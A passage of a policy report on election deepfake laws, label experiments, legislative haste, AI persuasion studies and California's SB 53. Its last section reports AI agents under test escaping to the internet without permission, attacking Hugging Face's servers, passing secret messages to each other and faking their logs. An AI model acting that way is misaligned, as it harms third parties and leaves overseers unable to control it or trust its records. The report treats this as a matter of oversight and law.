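These totals cover ads that use AI, whether or not the ads are deceptive. Wesleyan counts an ad if its disclaimer mentions AI, if news reports or the ad-tracking firm AdImpact have identified AI in it, or if Wesleyan's staff spot likely AI content and the team confirms it. An ad qualifies whether AI generated or only enhanced it, so a harmless synthetic background counts as much as a fabricated confession. One of the ads Wesleyan calls an obvious deepfake showed a Republican candidate for governor of Maine holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back. Many viewers would take that as an insult, not as a record of a meeting. Nobody seems to have sorted the 2026 ads by intent, as Kapoor and Narayanan did for 2024, so the surge in spending does not contradict their findings.

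Wesleyan describes its totals as undercounts because many uses of AI are hard to detect and no federal law requires a label. The totals also cover only paid advertising. The 2024 Harris video reached a very large audience through an ordinary post on X, in a year when Wesleyan found almost no paid AI ads. In June 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas posted an image of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, as a woman. According to Google's AI tool, AI had generated or edited most or all of the image. Wesleyan's totals would not include that post unless someone paid to promote it.

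Even so, the $187 million spent on known AI ads was less than 3% of total political ad spending. That total had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026).

The fall in the share of ads with disclaimers, from 48% to 27%, may partly reflect a change in how Wesleyan found the ads. In May, its staff had only just begun checking ads themselves, and the project relied heavily on news reports and on searches for disclaimers, which turn up labelled ads. Later checks could find more of the unlabelled ones. There is stronger evidence that the share is low than that it fell. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) also reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos had no disclosure. In September, ads without disclaimers made up 69% of the ads but 78% of the spending. Many of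 them broke no law, because some states require no label and others exempt ads that aren't deceptive or that run outside the pre-election window.

### From belief to votes

In an experiment, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed more than 5,000 Americans fabricated scandals about Senator Elizabeth Warren in different formats. More than four in ten of those who saw the deepfake video believed it, but text and audio versions of the same claims fooled about as many people. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that AI video has no special power to persuade, though it also means that a deepfake can persuade many people, as other kinds of false news already do.

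Strategists and experts interviewed for The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* said the deepfake ads appeared effective, though strategists sell campaign services and have an interest in saying so. The article also cites a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Creative Communications*, which found that people struggle to identify deepfakes and that the fakes affect their opinions.

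None of this evidence shows how many votes deepfakes changed. In an experiment, participants usually see a fake once and answer questions minutes later. During a campaign, voters may also hear the target's denial, see news coverage, or forget the fake, and some may have decided how to vote months earlier. Researchers cannot randomly assign a fake to half a state's voters before an election. They also cannot simply compare places with many AI ads to places with few, because campaigns spend the most where races are close.

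Polls are too imprecise to show whether a deepfake changed the result of a close election. Suppose a fifth of voters see a deepfake and one in 50 of them switches from the target to the opponent. That is 0.4% of all voters, and it changes the gap between the candidates by 0.8 percentage points. This is enough to decide a very close race, but a poll of 1,000 people could not detect it, because the margin of error on the gap is about six points. A legislature can reasonably worry about an effect of that size, but no study of past elections has shown one.

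### What viewers do with a label

The largest test of labels on misleading AI images, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, comprised two experiments with 7,579 Americans, according to the Kansas Press Association article on state laws. Participants who saw warning labels were less likely to believe the posts' claims. But labels that only identified an image as AI-generated did little to change how willing people said they were to share or otherwise engage with it.

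The distinction matters because state laws prescribe different labels. Montana requires a sentence telling viewers that the content falsely appears to be authentic or truthful, while Arizona accepts any clear notice that an item includes AI-generated content. If the experiments are a good guide, the Arizona wording would make some viewers more sceptical but do little to stop the fake from spreading.

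A label can also make people doubt things that are true. In experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi labelled some news headlines as AI-generated. Participants rated those headlines as less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline "false".

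Even an accurate label on a political ad can mislead viewers. In 2026, AI-made clips showed Talarico reading out his posts from X. PolitiFact found that the posts were real but that he had never recorded the readings. A label saying that AI made the clips would be correct, but it might lead some viewers to doubt that he had written the posts.

#### Believing the warning and still judging the candidate

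In three experiments with several hundred participants, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky found that warning people about a deepfake reduced its influence but did not remove it. Participants watched a deepfake of a person confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and some saw a warning first. The video still affected the judgments of people who said they believed the warning. This is evidence against the idea behind labels, that viewers who know a video is fake will disregard it.

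This result is the most troubling for disclosure laws, because a fabricated confession is close to what legislators fear most. But participants knew nothing else about the person in the video. Voters usually know more about a candidate for governor, so a fake should influence them less. A first-time candidate for a state legislature is more like the person in the video.

#### Who pays for the label

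In 2024, Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues at New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed participants ads for invented candidates, some with disclaimers based on the wording that Michigan and Florida require. The disclaimers made people think less of the candidate who had run the ad. This effect was clearest for attack ads, but the disclaimers did not improve people's opinion of the candidate being attacked.

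A label therefore does little to directly repair the harm to a deepfake's target. The penalty might still deter campaigns from making attack deepfakes, but it also gives them a reason to leave the label off. A survey by the foundation of the political consultants' trade association, reported by Greenwood, suggests that voters could react strongly. It found that 95% of likely voters thought it unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said, and 84% objected to an AI voice that sounds like the campaign's own candidate, although that may deceive nobody.

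A campaign in a state with a disclosure law has to weigh voters' disapproval of a labeled ad against the penalty for omitting the label. Arizona's fine starts at $10 a day, so labeling an ad could easily hurt a campaign more than paying the fine.

#### Outside the laboratory

Viewers also have to notice the label. Experiments tend to overstate how many would, because participants are looking at a screen and know they will have to answer questions. A voter who half-watches a TV ad during dinner pays much less attention. The cashier video in Colorado showed its notice in small text for about three seconds. Rules on size and duration address this problem, but judges in California and Hawaii objected to them, among other things.

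Only 27% of known AI ads carry a disclaimer, so even a label that worked perfectly would have no effect on most of them. Labels could also make the unlabelled ones more believable, because people who get used to seeing labels on AI content may assume that an ad without one is real, even if it is an AI ad that legally needed no label.

### Altered footage of ballot counting

Most election deepfake laws protect candidates. The Los Angeles County registrar reported that during California's primary in June 2026, people used AI to alter publicly available footage of ballot counting to support false claims of fraud. Powers Gardner and Cleland, who cite Politico's account, write that election officials now worry more about this kind of fabricated evidence than about fake candidate ads.

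A law that covers only fakes of candidates does not apply to such a video. Claims about the count do the most damage on election night and in the following days, when a law whose window ends on election day no longer applies. Minnesota's ban protects anyone shown in a deepfake, so it could cover a fake of an election worker, but its window also ends with the vote.

California had tried to deal with this in AB 2839. The law's rules on fakes of voting equipment and ballots continued to apply after election day, but a federal judge ruled against the law ten months before the altered footage appeared. Those rules fitted this harm best, and they failed along with the rules on parody, although the two raise different problems. Few satirists need to alter footage of a ballot count, and a court can check altered footage objectively against the original recording.

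Maryland relies partly on corrections. Its chief election administrator must issue a public correction after learning of a credible case of false information about how to vote, voters' rights or the results, according to the Kansas Press Association article. The State Board of Elections also runs a web page on rumors. Since June 1, 2026, the administrator has also been able to ask a court to order the removal of such misinformation, though not from an online service that hosts other people's posts. The correction duty restricts nobody's speech, so it should be easy to defend in court. But people who already suspect the officials of fraud may not believe a correction from them. Publishing the unaltered footage next to the fake would help, because viewers could check for themselves.

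### Real footage that people call fake

As deepfakes become common, politicians can also dismiss genuine recordings as AI-generated, a benefit researchers call the liar's dividend. California's civil-liberties groups warned of it in 2019.

Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the tactic in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician, and some also read a statement in which the politician called the story misinformation. The denial won back some support when participants had only read about the scandal, but it mostly failed when they had seen video. But these experiments took place before convincing AI video was widely available, and people who have since seen many fakes may find such denials more believable.

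Viewers can mistake real footage for AI-generated video even when no politician encourages them to. In 2024, a video spread of the British member of Parliament Rachael Maskell telling a crowd that the country must "keep going" with mass migration. It looked AI-generated because her lips did not seem to match the words and the BBC logo seemed to move. Verdict reports that the footage was real but came from a 2015 rally, and that people were presenting it as recent. The video misled people about when she had spoken, but an AI label would have been false and a deepfake law would not have applied.

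The resulting doubt may affect more people than any single fake. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of BuzzFeed's deepfake video of Barack Obama, which Marc Berman cited when he proposed California's first law. The video left more people uncertain than deceived, and those who felt uncertain trusted news on social media less. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Nate Persily of Stanford argues that Americans were already losing faith that elite institutions would tell them the truth, and that AI makes this worse. Disclosure laws might reduce the doubt if nearly every AI ad carried a label, because voters could then trust ads without one. But about three quarters of known AI ads were unlabelled, so voters in 2026 could learn almost nothing from a missing label.

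## Did haste cause the defects? The cases compared

The main election deepfake laws took between 27 and 226 days to make and were approved between 49 and 544 days before the next general election.

| Law | Days to make | Days from approval to next general election | Type | First known use | In court by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 751 (2019) | 123 | 508 | Ban | Complaint, September 2026 | No challenge known |
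| California AB 730 (2019) | 226, the last 101 as a deepfake bill | 397 | Label | None known | No challenge known |
| Minnesota's ban (2023) | under 150 | about 530 | Ban | None known | In force, free-speech claims undecided |
| Colorado HB 24-1147 (2024) | 116 | 165 | Label | Complaint, August 2026 | No ruling on validity |
| Arizona HB 2394 and SB 1359 (2024) | under 150 | about 165 | Court declaration; label | Lawsuit, July 2026 | No ruling on validity known |
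| Hawaii Act 191 (2024) | under 200 | about 120 | Label | None known | Blocked, January 2026 |
| California AB 2839 (2024) | 215 | 49 | Ban, with a label for parody | None known | Mostly blocked, October 2024; fully, August 2025 |
| California AB 2655 (2024) | about 215 | 49 | Platform duties | None known | Blocked, August 2025; appeal pending |
| California AB 2355 (2024) | about 215 | 49 | Label | None known | No challenge known |
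| Montana SB 25 (2025) | 149 | 544 | Label | Complaints, April 2026 | Blocked for two plaintiffs, September 2026 |
| South Korea, Article 82-8 (2023) | about 50 | 104 | Ban, with labels earlier | Removal requests, 2024 | Complaint pending |
| Singapore's Act (2024) | 36 | 200 | Ban | None known against a candidate deepfake | No challenge known |
| Brazil's rules (2026 version) | 27 | 216 | Ban and label | Rulings on the 2024 version | No ruling against them known |

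The American counts run from a bill's introduction to its signature, and "under" marks bills introduced at some point in that year's session. South Korea's count runs from a committee's first discussion to the Assembly's vote, Singapore's from introduction to Parliament's vote, and Brazil's from the public hearing to the electoral court's vote.

Haste explains some timing defects and one serious mistake in California. But it is a poor explanation for most of the wording that judges rejected, because that wording had usually been in the bills for months.

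### What the dates can show

Judges have blocked four of the eleven American laws: AB 2839, AB 2655, Hawaii's Act 191 and, for two plaintiffs, Montana's SB 25. Governors signed the first three within about four months of a general election. Of the seven that judges have not blocked, only AB 2355 was signed that close to an election. This is weak support for the haste explanation, because a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eleven even if timing made no difference.

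The time bills spent in the legislature is evidence against haste as the cause. Colorado's bill took 116 days and Texas's took 123, and both laws still stand, while AB 2839 took 215 days.

The cases are also few, and they are far from independent. Governor Gavin Newsom signed three of the eleven laws on the same day. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (in California, Minnesota and Montana) and Alliance Defending Freedom (in California and Hawaii) were behind most of the lawsuits. These legal groups presumably pick laws they expect to defeat, so a law may survive because nobody chose to sue over it. California, Hawaii and Montana are all in the Ninth Circuit, so the three judges worked from the same appellate precedents. The seven states stand out because they legislated early or because somebody sued or complained. Another 24 states have laws that seem to have attracted no major lawsuit.

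States also passed many deepfake laws outside election years. Ballotpedia counted 64 new state laws on deepfakes of all kinds by July 10, 2025, compared with 52 by the same date in 2024. The number of states with laws on political deepfakes rose from 21 to 28 in the first half of 2025.

### When each defect entered the text

With so few cases, the drafts are better evidence than the totals. If haste caused a defect, it should have first appeared in a late draft, when legislators had little time to notice it.

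Starting earlier would have avoided some timing problems. AB 2839 took effect in the middle of the election window it covered, so campaigns had no time to learn the rules. South Korea's 90-day window opened before its ban was in force.

The two clearest American examples of unclear dates come from laws made well ahead of an election, although this defect, too, looks like the result of haste. Texas banned certain videos "within 30 days of an election" without explaining whether early voting counts. It is unclear when Montana's 60-day window ends, and the wording that causes the problem was already in an August 2024 draft, eight months before the final vote.

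| Defect | In the text by | Time left before the final vote |
|---|---|---|
| AB 2839: label on parody | August 15 or 23, 2024 | 6 to 14 days |
| AB 2839: harm to "electoral prospects" | June 24, 2024 | at least 66 days |
| AB 2839: almost any viewer can sue | April 10, 2024 | at least 141 days |
| AB 2655: conflict with Section 230 | March 21, 2024 | about five months |
| SB 25: intent to injure a reputation | August 28, 2024 | at least 229 days |
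| SB 25: unclear end of the window | August 28, 2024 | at least 229 days |

The parody label is the best evidence for the haste explanation. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2839* (2024) shows that the bill still exempted satire and parody outright in July 2024. The plaintiffs say senators removed that exemption after Newsom's July 28 post about the Harris video. Plural's *AB 2839* lists only two later amendments, on August 15 and 23, and the legislature gave final approval on August 29. The committee's staff wrote their constitutional analysis before the label existed.

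The label was only one of the reasons AB 2839 failed. The judge also found the phrase "electoral prospects" too vague, and legislators had added that phrase during the slower part of the process. The version described in the California Assembly Committee on Elections' *AB 2839* (2024) covered fakes spread "with the intent to influence an election" and did not require any likely harm. By June 24, legislators had limited the ban on candidate deepfakes to those reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. They were probably trying to narrow the bill.

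### Wording copied from other laws

The rule on the size of the parody label came from AB 730, the 2019 law, which required a label on a video to be at least as large as any other text. In the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024), Robert Weissman of Public Citizen suggested that this unusual requirement might have influenced the judge. It had attracted no lawsuit in the five years it applied to deceptive fakes. In August 2024, legislators extended it to parody, where a large label does far more damage. Haste and copying both contributed to the defect, because legislators reused an old rule for a different kind of content with little time to consider the effect.

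Montana copied the most damaging clause in its deepfake law from Public Citizen, an advocacy group. The group's *Model State Law on Deceptive and Fraudulent Deepfakes in Election Communications* defines a deepfake partly by the maker's intent to injure the reputation of a candidate or party "or otherwise deceive a voter". In May 2024, *Use of AI in Elections* (Power, 2024) gave a Montana committee that definition, along with wording from federal agencies and seven other states. The Montana Legislature's draft of August 28 repeats more than 80 consecutive words of the definition as Power quoted it. Two years later, Judge Susan Watters ruled that this definition discriminated by viewpoint because it treated attacks more strictly than flattery.

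The model bill also covers people who "should have known" that an item was a deepfake. Montana adopted the same standard, and critics attacked it for punishing carelessness.

Deadlines can encourage copying, since a finished text saves weeks of drafting. Public Citizen makes copying easier by offering legislators staff to adapt its bills to their state, according to *Model Artificial Intelligence Legislation for State Lawmakers*. But Montana had time to write its own definition. The state's committee added AI in elections to its study plan in January 2024, 16 months before the governor signed the bill.

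The committee and the full legislature used that time to improve other parts of the law. The August draft applied to any person and exempted satire only if it carried the label. The final law covers only people working in an official election capacity and seems to exempt satire even without a label. With more time, legislators fixed the problems they noticed, but they did not change the borrowed definition.

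Nobody seems to have measured how much wording the state election laws share, although the method exists. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) counts identical runs of five, eight and ten words in states' guidance on AI for schools. It traces one passage, for example, from a template by the group TeachAI to the guidance of West Virginia and Utah. A similar count of deepfake statutes could show whether states that legislated close to an election copied more.

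### A technology or a harm

Another possible explanation is that legislators described a technology when they should have described a harm. In testimony to the US Senate Rules Committee, the technology lawyer Neil Chilson argued that AI is hard to define and that most political ads already contain content made partly with it. In April 2024, the California Assembly's election staff similarly noted that a convincing fake made without digital tools would threaten an election as much as a digital one. They asked whether AB 2839 needed to be limited to digital fakes, but legislators kept the limit.

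Such wording leaves gaps. Colorado's law, for example, doesn't cover crude edits made without generative AI. But courts have rarely decided a case on this wording. The undefined phrase "digital technology" counted against Hawaii's law, but the main objections to AB 2839 and SB 25 would also apply to a law that didn't mention computers. As Powers Gardner and Cleland point out, courts are sceptical of any law against deceptive political speech.

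### Whether legislators had warnings

The lawyers and analysts who advised California's legislators anticipated the constitutional question. The Assembly's election staff cited *Alvarez*, the Supreme Court case on false claims about medals, and predicted that a lawsuit would depend on whether the bill was narrowly tailored. They left that question to the Assembly Judiciary Committee. They also noted that the limits protecting the bill in court might make it less effective against deepfakes.

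The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff wrote that the bill "may face legal challenge" but was "arguably narrowly tailored". Their constitutional discussion relied on *Garrison v. Louisiana* (1964), in which the Supreme Court denied protection to knowing lies about public officials. It did not mention *Alvarez*, a later case that gives false speech more protection. With a few more weeks, the staff might have found *Alvarez*. But they had correctly identified strict scrutiny as the test, and more time might not have changed their legal judgment that the bill could pass it.

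Montana's legislative lawyers had an even clearer warning available. According to Plural's *SB 25*, the draft entered legal review on October 30, 2024, four weeks after the judge in California blocked most of AB 2839. The lawyers would formally flag a conflict with the constitution in a legal note, but Montana Free Press lists none for the bill. They may have seen no problem, since Montana's bill required a label and California's was mainly a ban, or they may have raised their doubts informally.

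Vermont is the best test of what a slow process with good legal advice can do. When a Senate committee heard its bill on January 28, 2025, Coleman (2025), testifying for the free-speech group FIRE, warned that a court had already blocked a similar law in California. The following January, the legislature's counsel gave legislators the final *Kohls v. Bonta* ruling against that law. The governor signed the bill on March 5, 2026 (BillSponsor, *Vermont Senate Bill 23*), 401 days after the first hearing.

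The final text, the Vermont Legislature's *An act relating to the use of synthetic media in elections* (2026), still covers realistic fakes of a candidate that injure "the reputation of a political candidate". A second clause covers attempts to unduly influence an election by giving voters materially false information, which could include some flattering fakes. Montana's SB 25 also had a broader second clause, but that didn't save it. No court seems to have ruled on Vermont's law, and the Montana decision doesn't bind judges there. But even after a year of hearings and explicit warnings, Vermont's legislature kept the feature that was about to fail in court in Montana.

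### The wish to be seen acting

Legislators may accept a legal risk because voting for a popular bill benefits them at once, while a court may not rule until after the election. The lopsided votes are consistent with this: the California Assembly passed AB 2839 by 59 to 4, and Montana's Senate gave SB 25 its final approval by 45 to 3. Beller (2025) told Vermont legislators in *AI Election Deepfakes* that votes in some states were unanimous and that most failed bills had run out of time. But lopsided votes are weak evidence of motive, because legislators may have sincerely agreed with the bills.

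Interest in passing AB 2839 before the 2024 election was much stronger than interest in correcting it afterwards, though supporters may also have been waiting for the court's final ruling. Sixteen organisations supported the bill before the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2024. The next year, its sponsor tried to repair the law with a bill that would have narrowed who could sue, clarified the label rules and widened the satire exception. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 502* reports that no letters of support arrived in time. No replacement for AB 2839 seems to have taken effect.

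Incumbents may also have stood to gain from the rules themselves. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) ran AI detectors on campaign websites, X posts and emails in a study of 12,977 candidates from 2023 to 2025, and found significantly less detectable AI content from incumbents' campaigns than from challengers'. A limit on AI in campaigns therefore restricts the legislators who vote for it less than it restricts their opponents. This gives legislators a possible motive, but it is not evidence that they acted on it.

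The same study found that candidates in states with election deepfake laws did not produce measurably less AI content overall, although it found a modest difference in federal races. The laws could have been mostly symbolic, but they also target only deceptive media, so a candidate who uses AI to write a newsletter has no reason to stop. The study also counts some laws that had passed but were not yet in force. Its result is therefore little help in judging whether slower drafting would have made the laws more effective.

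### Research on hurried lawmaking

Reviews of legislation in other fields often blame haste for bad law. *Rushing to pass new laws without proper scrutiny would repeat past mistakes*, by the think tank IPPR, concludes that from 2019 to 2024 the British government often rushed major laws, drafted them poorly and then had to reverse course, citing the Illegal Migration Act 2023 as an example. The New Zealand Law Society's *The rule of law and good legislation* explains that haste can lead to bad law because officials have less time to consult the public and assess alternatives. This explanation fits the deepfake cases, because judges in California and Hawaii found no sign that legislators had explored less restrictive options. But examples of rushed laws that failed don't show how often unhurried laws fail too.

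Political scientists have tried to test whether haste produces poorly made laws, using data from Hungary. They used software to find amendments in the texts of laws passed from 1990 to 2014, and counted how often parliament changed each law within the same term, treating frequent changes as a sign of a poorly made law. They expected laws that took longer to pass, or that passed with broad support, to need fewer amendments. But the main predictors they reported were the length of the law and the parliamentary term in which it passed. This gives little support to the idea that more days in parliament make a better law, although Hungarian laws face different pressures from American ones.

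Their measure would also misclassify some deepfake laws. Minnesota amended its ban within about a year, so the ban would count as unstable even though it is still in force. AB 2839 would count as stable, because no amendment to it seems to have passed. Broad support would not distinguish good laws from bad ones either, since nearly all of these bills had it.

Research on shocks faces a similar problem, because laws that followed a scandal are easier to find than scandals that weren't followed by a law. The slowed-down Pelosi clip came before California's 2019 law, and fake endorsements by President Yoon came before South Korea's ban. But in Argentina's 2023 election, both main presidential candidates used deepfakes, and *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) reports that the country still has no specific law on election misinformation. Even South Korea began discussing a ban only when the next general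 election was near, so the election seems to have determined the timing of the law, although the shock supplied a reason for it.

### Why courts reached different results

American legislators also had to guess what the courts would allow, because no appeals court had ruled on whether an election deepfake law violates the First Amendment, and none had by early December 2026. The Eighth Circuit upheld the refusal to block Minnesota's ban because the challenger had delayed. California's pending appeal concerns platforms and Section 230. Hawaii settled its case.

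The R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025) reported that most states were choosing label requirements, which no federal court had yet blocked. Choosing labels was a sensible response to the first California ruling, but in 2026 judges in Hawaii and Montana blocked label laws as well. Legislators who waited for the first ruling learned to avoid a ban but could not yet know how courts would treat labels.

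More time would not have changed the constitutional doctrine. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) argues that AI-made political misinformation remains protected because it does not meaningfully fit any established exception. Not every scholar agrees, and Erwin Chemerinsky defended AB 730. But any state that regulates false election speech because of its content should expect strict scrutiny, however carefully it drafts the law. It can improve the law's odds of surviving by covering fewer speakers, requiring real intent and leaving satire alone.

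The American results differed partly for procedural reasons. The Babylon Bee sued Hawaii early and won a full ruling on free speech, while Mary Franson sued Minnesota late and did not get one. These outcomes don't show that Minnesota wrote the better statute, and no judge has compared the two. In Colorado and Arizona, people have filed complaints to get the laws enforced, but no known lawsuit has produced a ruling on whether the laws are valid.

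In the United States, Christopher Kohls obtained an order against AB 2839 in 15 days. Challengers elsewhere face different constitutional rules and have fewer opportunities to stop a law quickly. Singapore's constitution lets Parliament restrict speech when it considers this necessary or expedient for purposes such as public order, so courts are much less able to insist on the least restrictive rule. In Brazil, the court that wrote the deepfake rules also hears appeals about them. South Korea's Constitutional Court considers whether a restriction is excessive, but Open Net Korea filed its complaint almost two years after the ban passed and was still waiting for a decision 14 months later.

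The fastest laws in the comparison, those of Brazil, Singapore and South Korea, are all still in force, more because of those countries' courts than because of how the laws were drafted. An American judge who followed the California and Hawaii rulings would almost certainly block South Korea's ban, even if the National Assembly had debated it for two years.

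## Writing AI law under a deadline so that it can be corrected

Most election deepfake laws apply only to realistic images, audio or video of a person. They don't cover text conversations, in which AI systems can now change people's political opinions without imitating anyone. A court can block a law that restricts too much speech, but it can't extend a law to fill a gap like this.

### Persuasion without a likeness

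In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems against skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further.

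The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the conversation's effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were bad at noticing false claims.

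In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to an AI raised it by about 21 pence. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so a campaign would gain most from conversations shortly before a vote.

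In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in experiments with 19,145 participants that leading AI models persuaded people more than standard campaign ads did.

But participants in such experiments agree to discuss politics, which most chatbot users rarely do. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in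 which an AI openly argued against their view.

The hidden arguments shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a hypothetical vote for a payment of $1,500 a month, that is about 1 percentage point compared with 21, and the 1-point shift could easily be chance. Four in ten users in the hidden-instruction group never saw the policy mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. Those who did see it still moved much less than people in the open conversation. Users also rated the altered chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. The experiment tested only one policy and a restrained instruction, so a company that specially trained a model to persuade might shift opinions more.

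The studies suggest that open canvassing by AI is a bigger concern for elections than a secretly biased chatbot. Most election deepfake laws wouldn't cover an AI that texts voters under its own name and sends them many claims, because it doesn't show a candidate saying or doing anything. Brazil's rules come closer to covering it, since campaigns there have to identify their chatbots. If legislators had hurried to regulate AI persuasion in 2024, they might well have targeted secret bias and missed open canvassing, which appears to have the stronger effect.

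### Expiry dates and scheduled rewrites

Legislators can't predict what AI will be able to do next, but they can make a law easier to correct. One way is a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. This shifts the burden of winning a vote from people who want to change the law to people who want to keep it.

The best-known American example of a sunset clause comes from surveillance law. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the September 11, 2001, attacks and set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. The expiry date forced Congress to debate them again, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. In March 2020, three surveillance powers lapsed because the House, the Senate and the president could not agree on terms. A sunset clause therefore sets a deadline for a decision, but it doesn't ensure that legislators will judge the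 law by how well it has worked. They may also have no evidence to judge it by, as when California extended its 2019 deepfake law without a single known case.

A scheduled rewrite requires officials to reissue the rules at fixed intervals, as Brazil's electoral court does before each election. US copyright law has used a similar method since 1998, when Congress banned people from breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress decides which uses to exempt from the ban. This has allowed exemptions for new products, such as smartphones and tractors that run on software, without a new statute each time.

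However, a review can correct only what the statute lets it change. The Librarian can grant exemptions but cannot change the ban itself. Regular reviews can also make a rule worse. In 2012, the Librarian declined to renew an exemption that let people unlock newly bought phones for use on another network, and Congress had to restore it in 2014.

### Letting an agency update the law

An agency can often act faster than a legislature, as the FCC did when it ruled on AI voices 18 days after the Biden robocall. But an agency's interpretation of a law may not last. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal trial courts do not have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the telephone law in lawsuits to enforce it. An agency can also decline to act, as the FEC mostly did on deepfakes.

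California considered delegation for its law on frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The bill's heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A threshold like 10^26 is easy to check but likely to become outdated, because better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computing.

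Legislators saw that problem and required the state's Department of Technology to review the definition every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the department can only recommend changes. According to a California State Assembly analysis, one version of an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a new state body update the definition itself from 2027. SB 53 keeps the decision with elected legislators, which makes it more accountable, but any update has to follow the ordinary legislative calendar.

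### Old offences and wording about harm

Prosecutors can sometimes apply an old law to a new technology. Federal wire fraud law dates from 1952 and mentions wire, radio and television, yet prosecutors use it against email scams and cryptocurrency fraud. It has lasted because the crime is the scheme to defraud, and the means of communication is a minor element.

Old criminal laws are hard to apply when new conduct lacks something the crime requires. Powers Gardner and Cleland, who favor relying on general offences, acknowledge that an appeals court recently overturned a prominent voter-deception conviction. Prosecutors had used a conspiracy law from the 1860s and 1870s but had not proved a conspiracy. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, raise a harder problem. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization.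 If an agent breaks into a computer and no employee told it to, prosecutors may struggle to show that anyone had the required intent.

Legislators can instead write a new law that targets a harm. Powers Gardner and Cleland give the example of a robocall that tells voters the wrong election date. A ban on that lie applies whether the caller uses a cloned voice or hires an actor, and legislators don't have to amend it when voice cloning improves. Powers Gardner and Cleland would also require proof that the caller meant to deceive voters or keep them from voting.

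Harm-based wording can apply too late, which is a serious weakness. This is tolerable for fraud, because a court can punish the offender and order repayment. Harm-based wording is much less useful in a law meant to give early warning of a disaster, as California found in 2026.

### SB 53 and the hack it did not cover

SB 53 was written without an election deadline. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in late September 2024 and convened a group of experts to advise on a replacement. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, introduced SB 53 in January 2025. According to his office, the bill wrote into law safety commitments that AI companies had already made voluntarily.

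Even so, legislators added SB 53's central provisions quickly. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced the transparency duties on July 9, 2025, 82 days before Newsom signed the bill. California's 2019 deepfake law took 101 days from the equivalent announcement to signing. But SB 53's drafters could draw on the experts' report and on a year of argument over SB 1047.

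They still made damaging changes late. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. The final text covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who merely notices a danger may not qualify. Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) attributes the bill's overall weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Late amendments can therefore damage a law even when no election is near.

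In June and July 2026, about six months after SB 53 took effect, AI agents that OpenAI was testing exploited a software flaw to get onto the internet without permission and look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents joined an attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. They also left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs.

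SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. At a hearing on August 10, a state emergency official said the hack "did not meet the threshold". The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one event.
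- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and outside a test designed to provoke such behavior.

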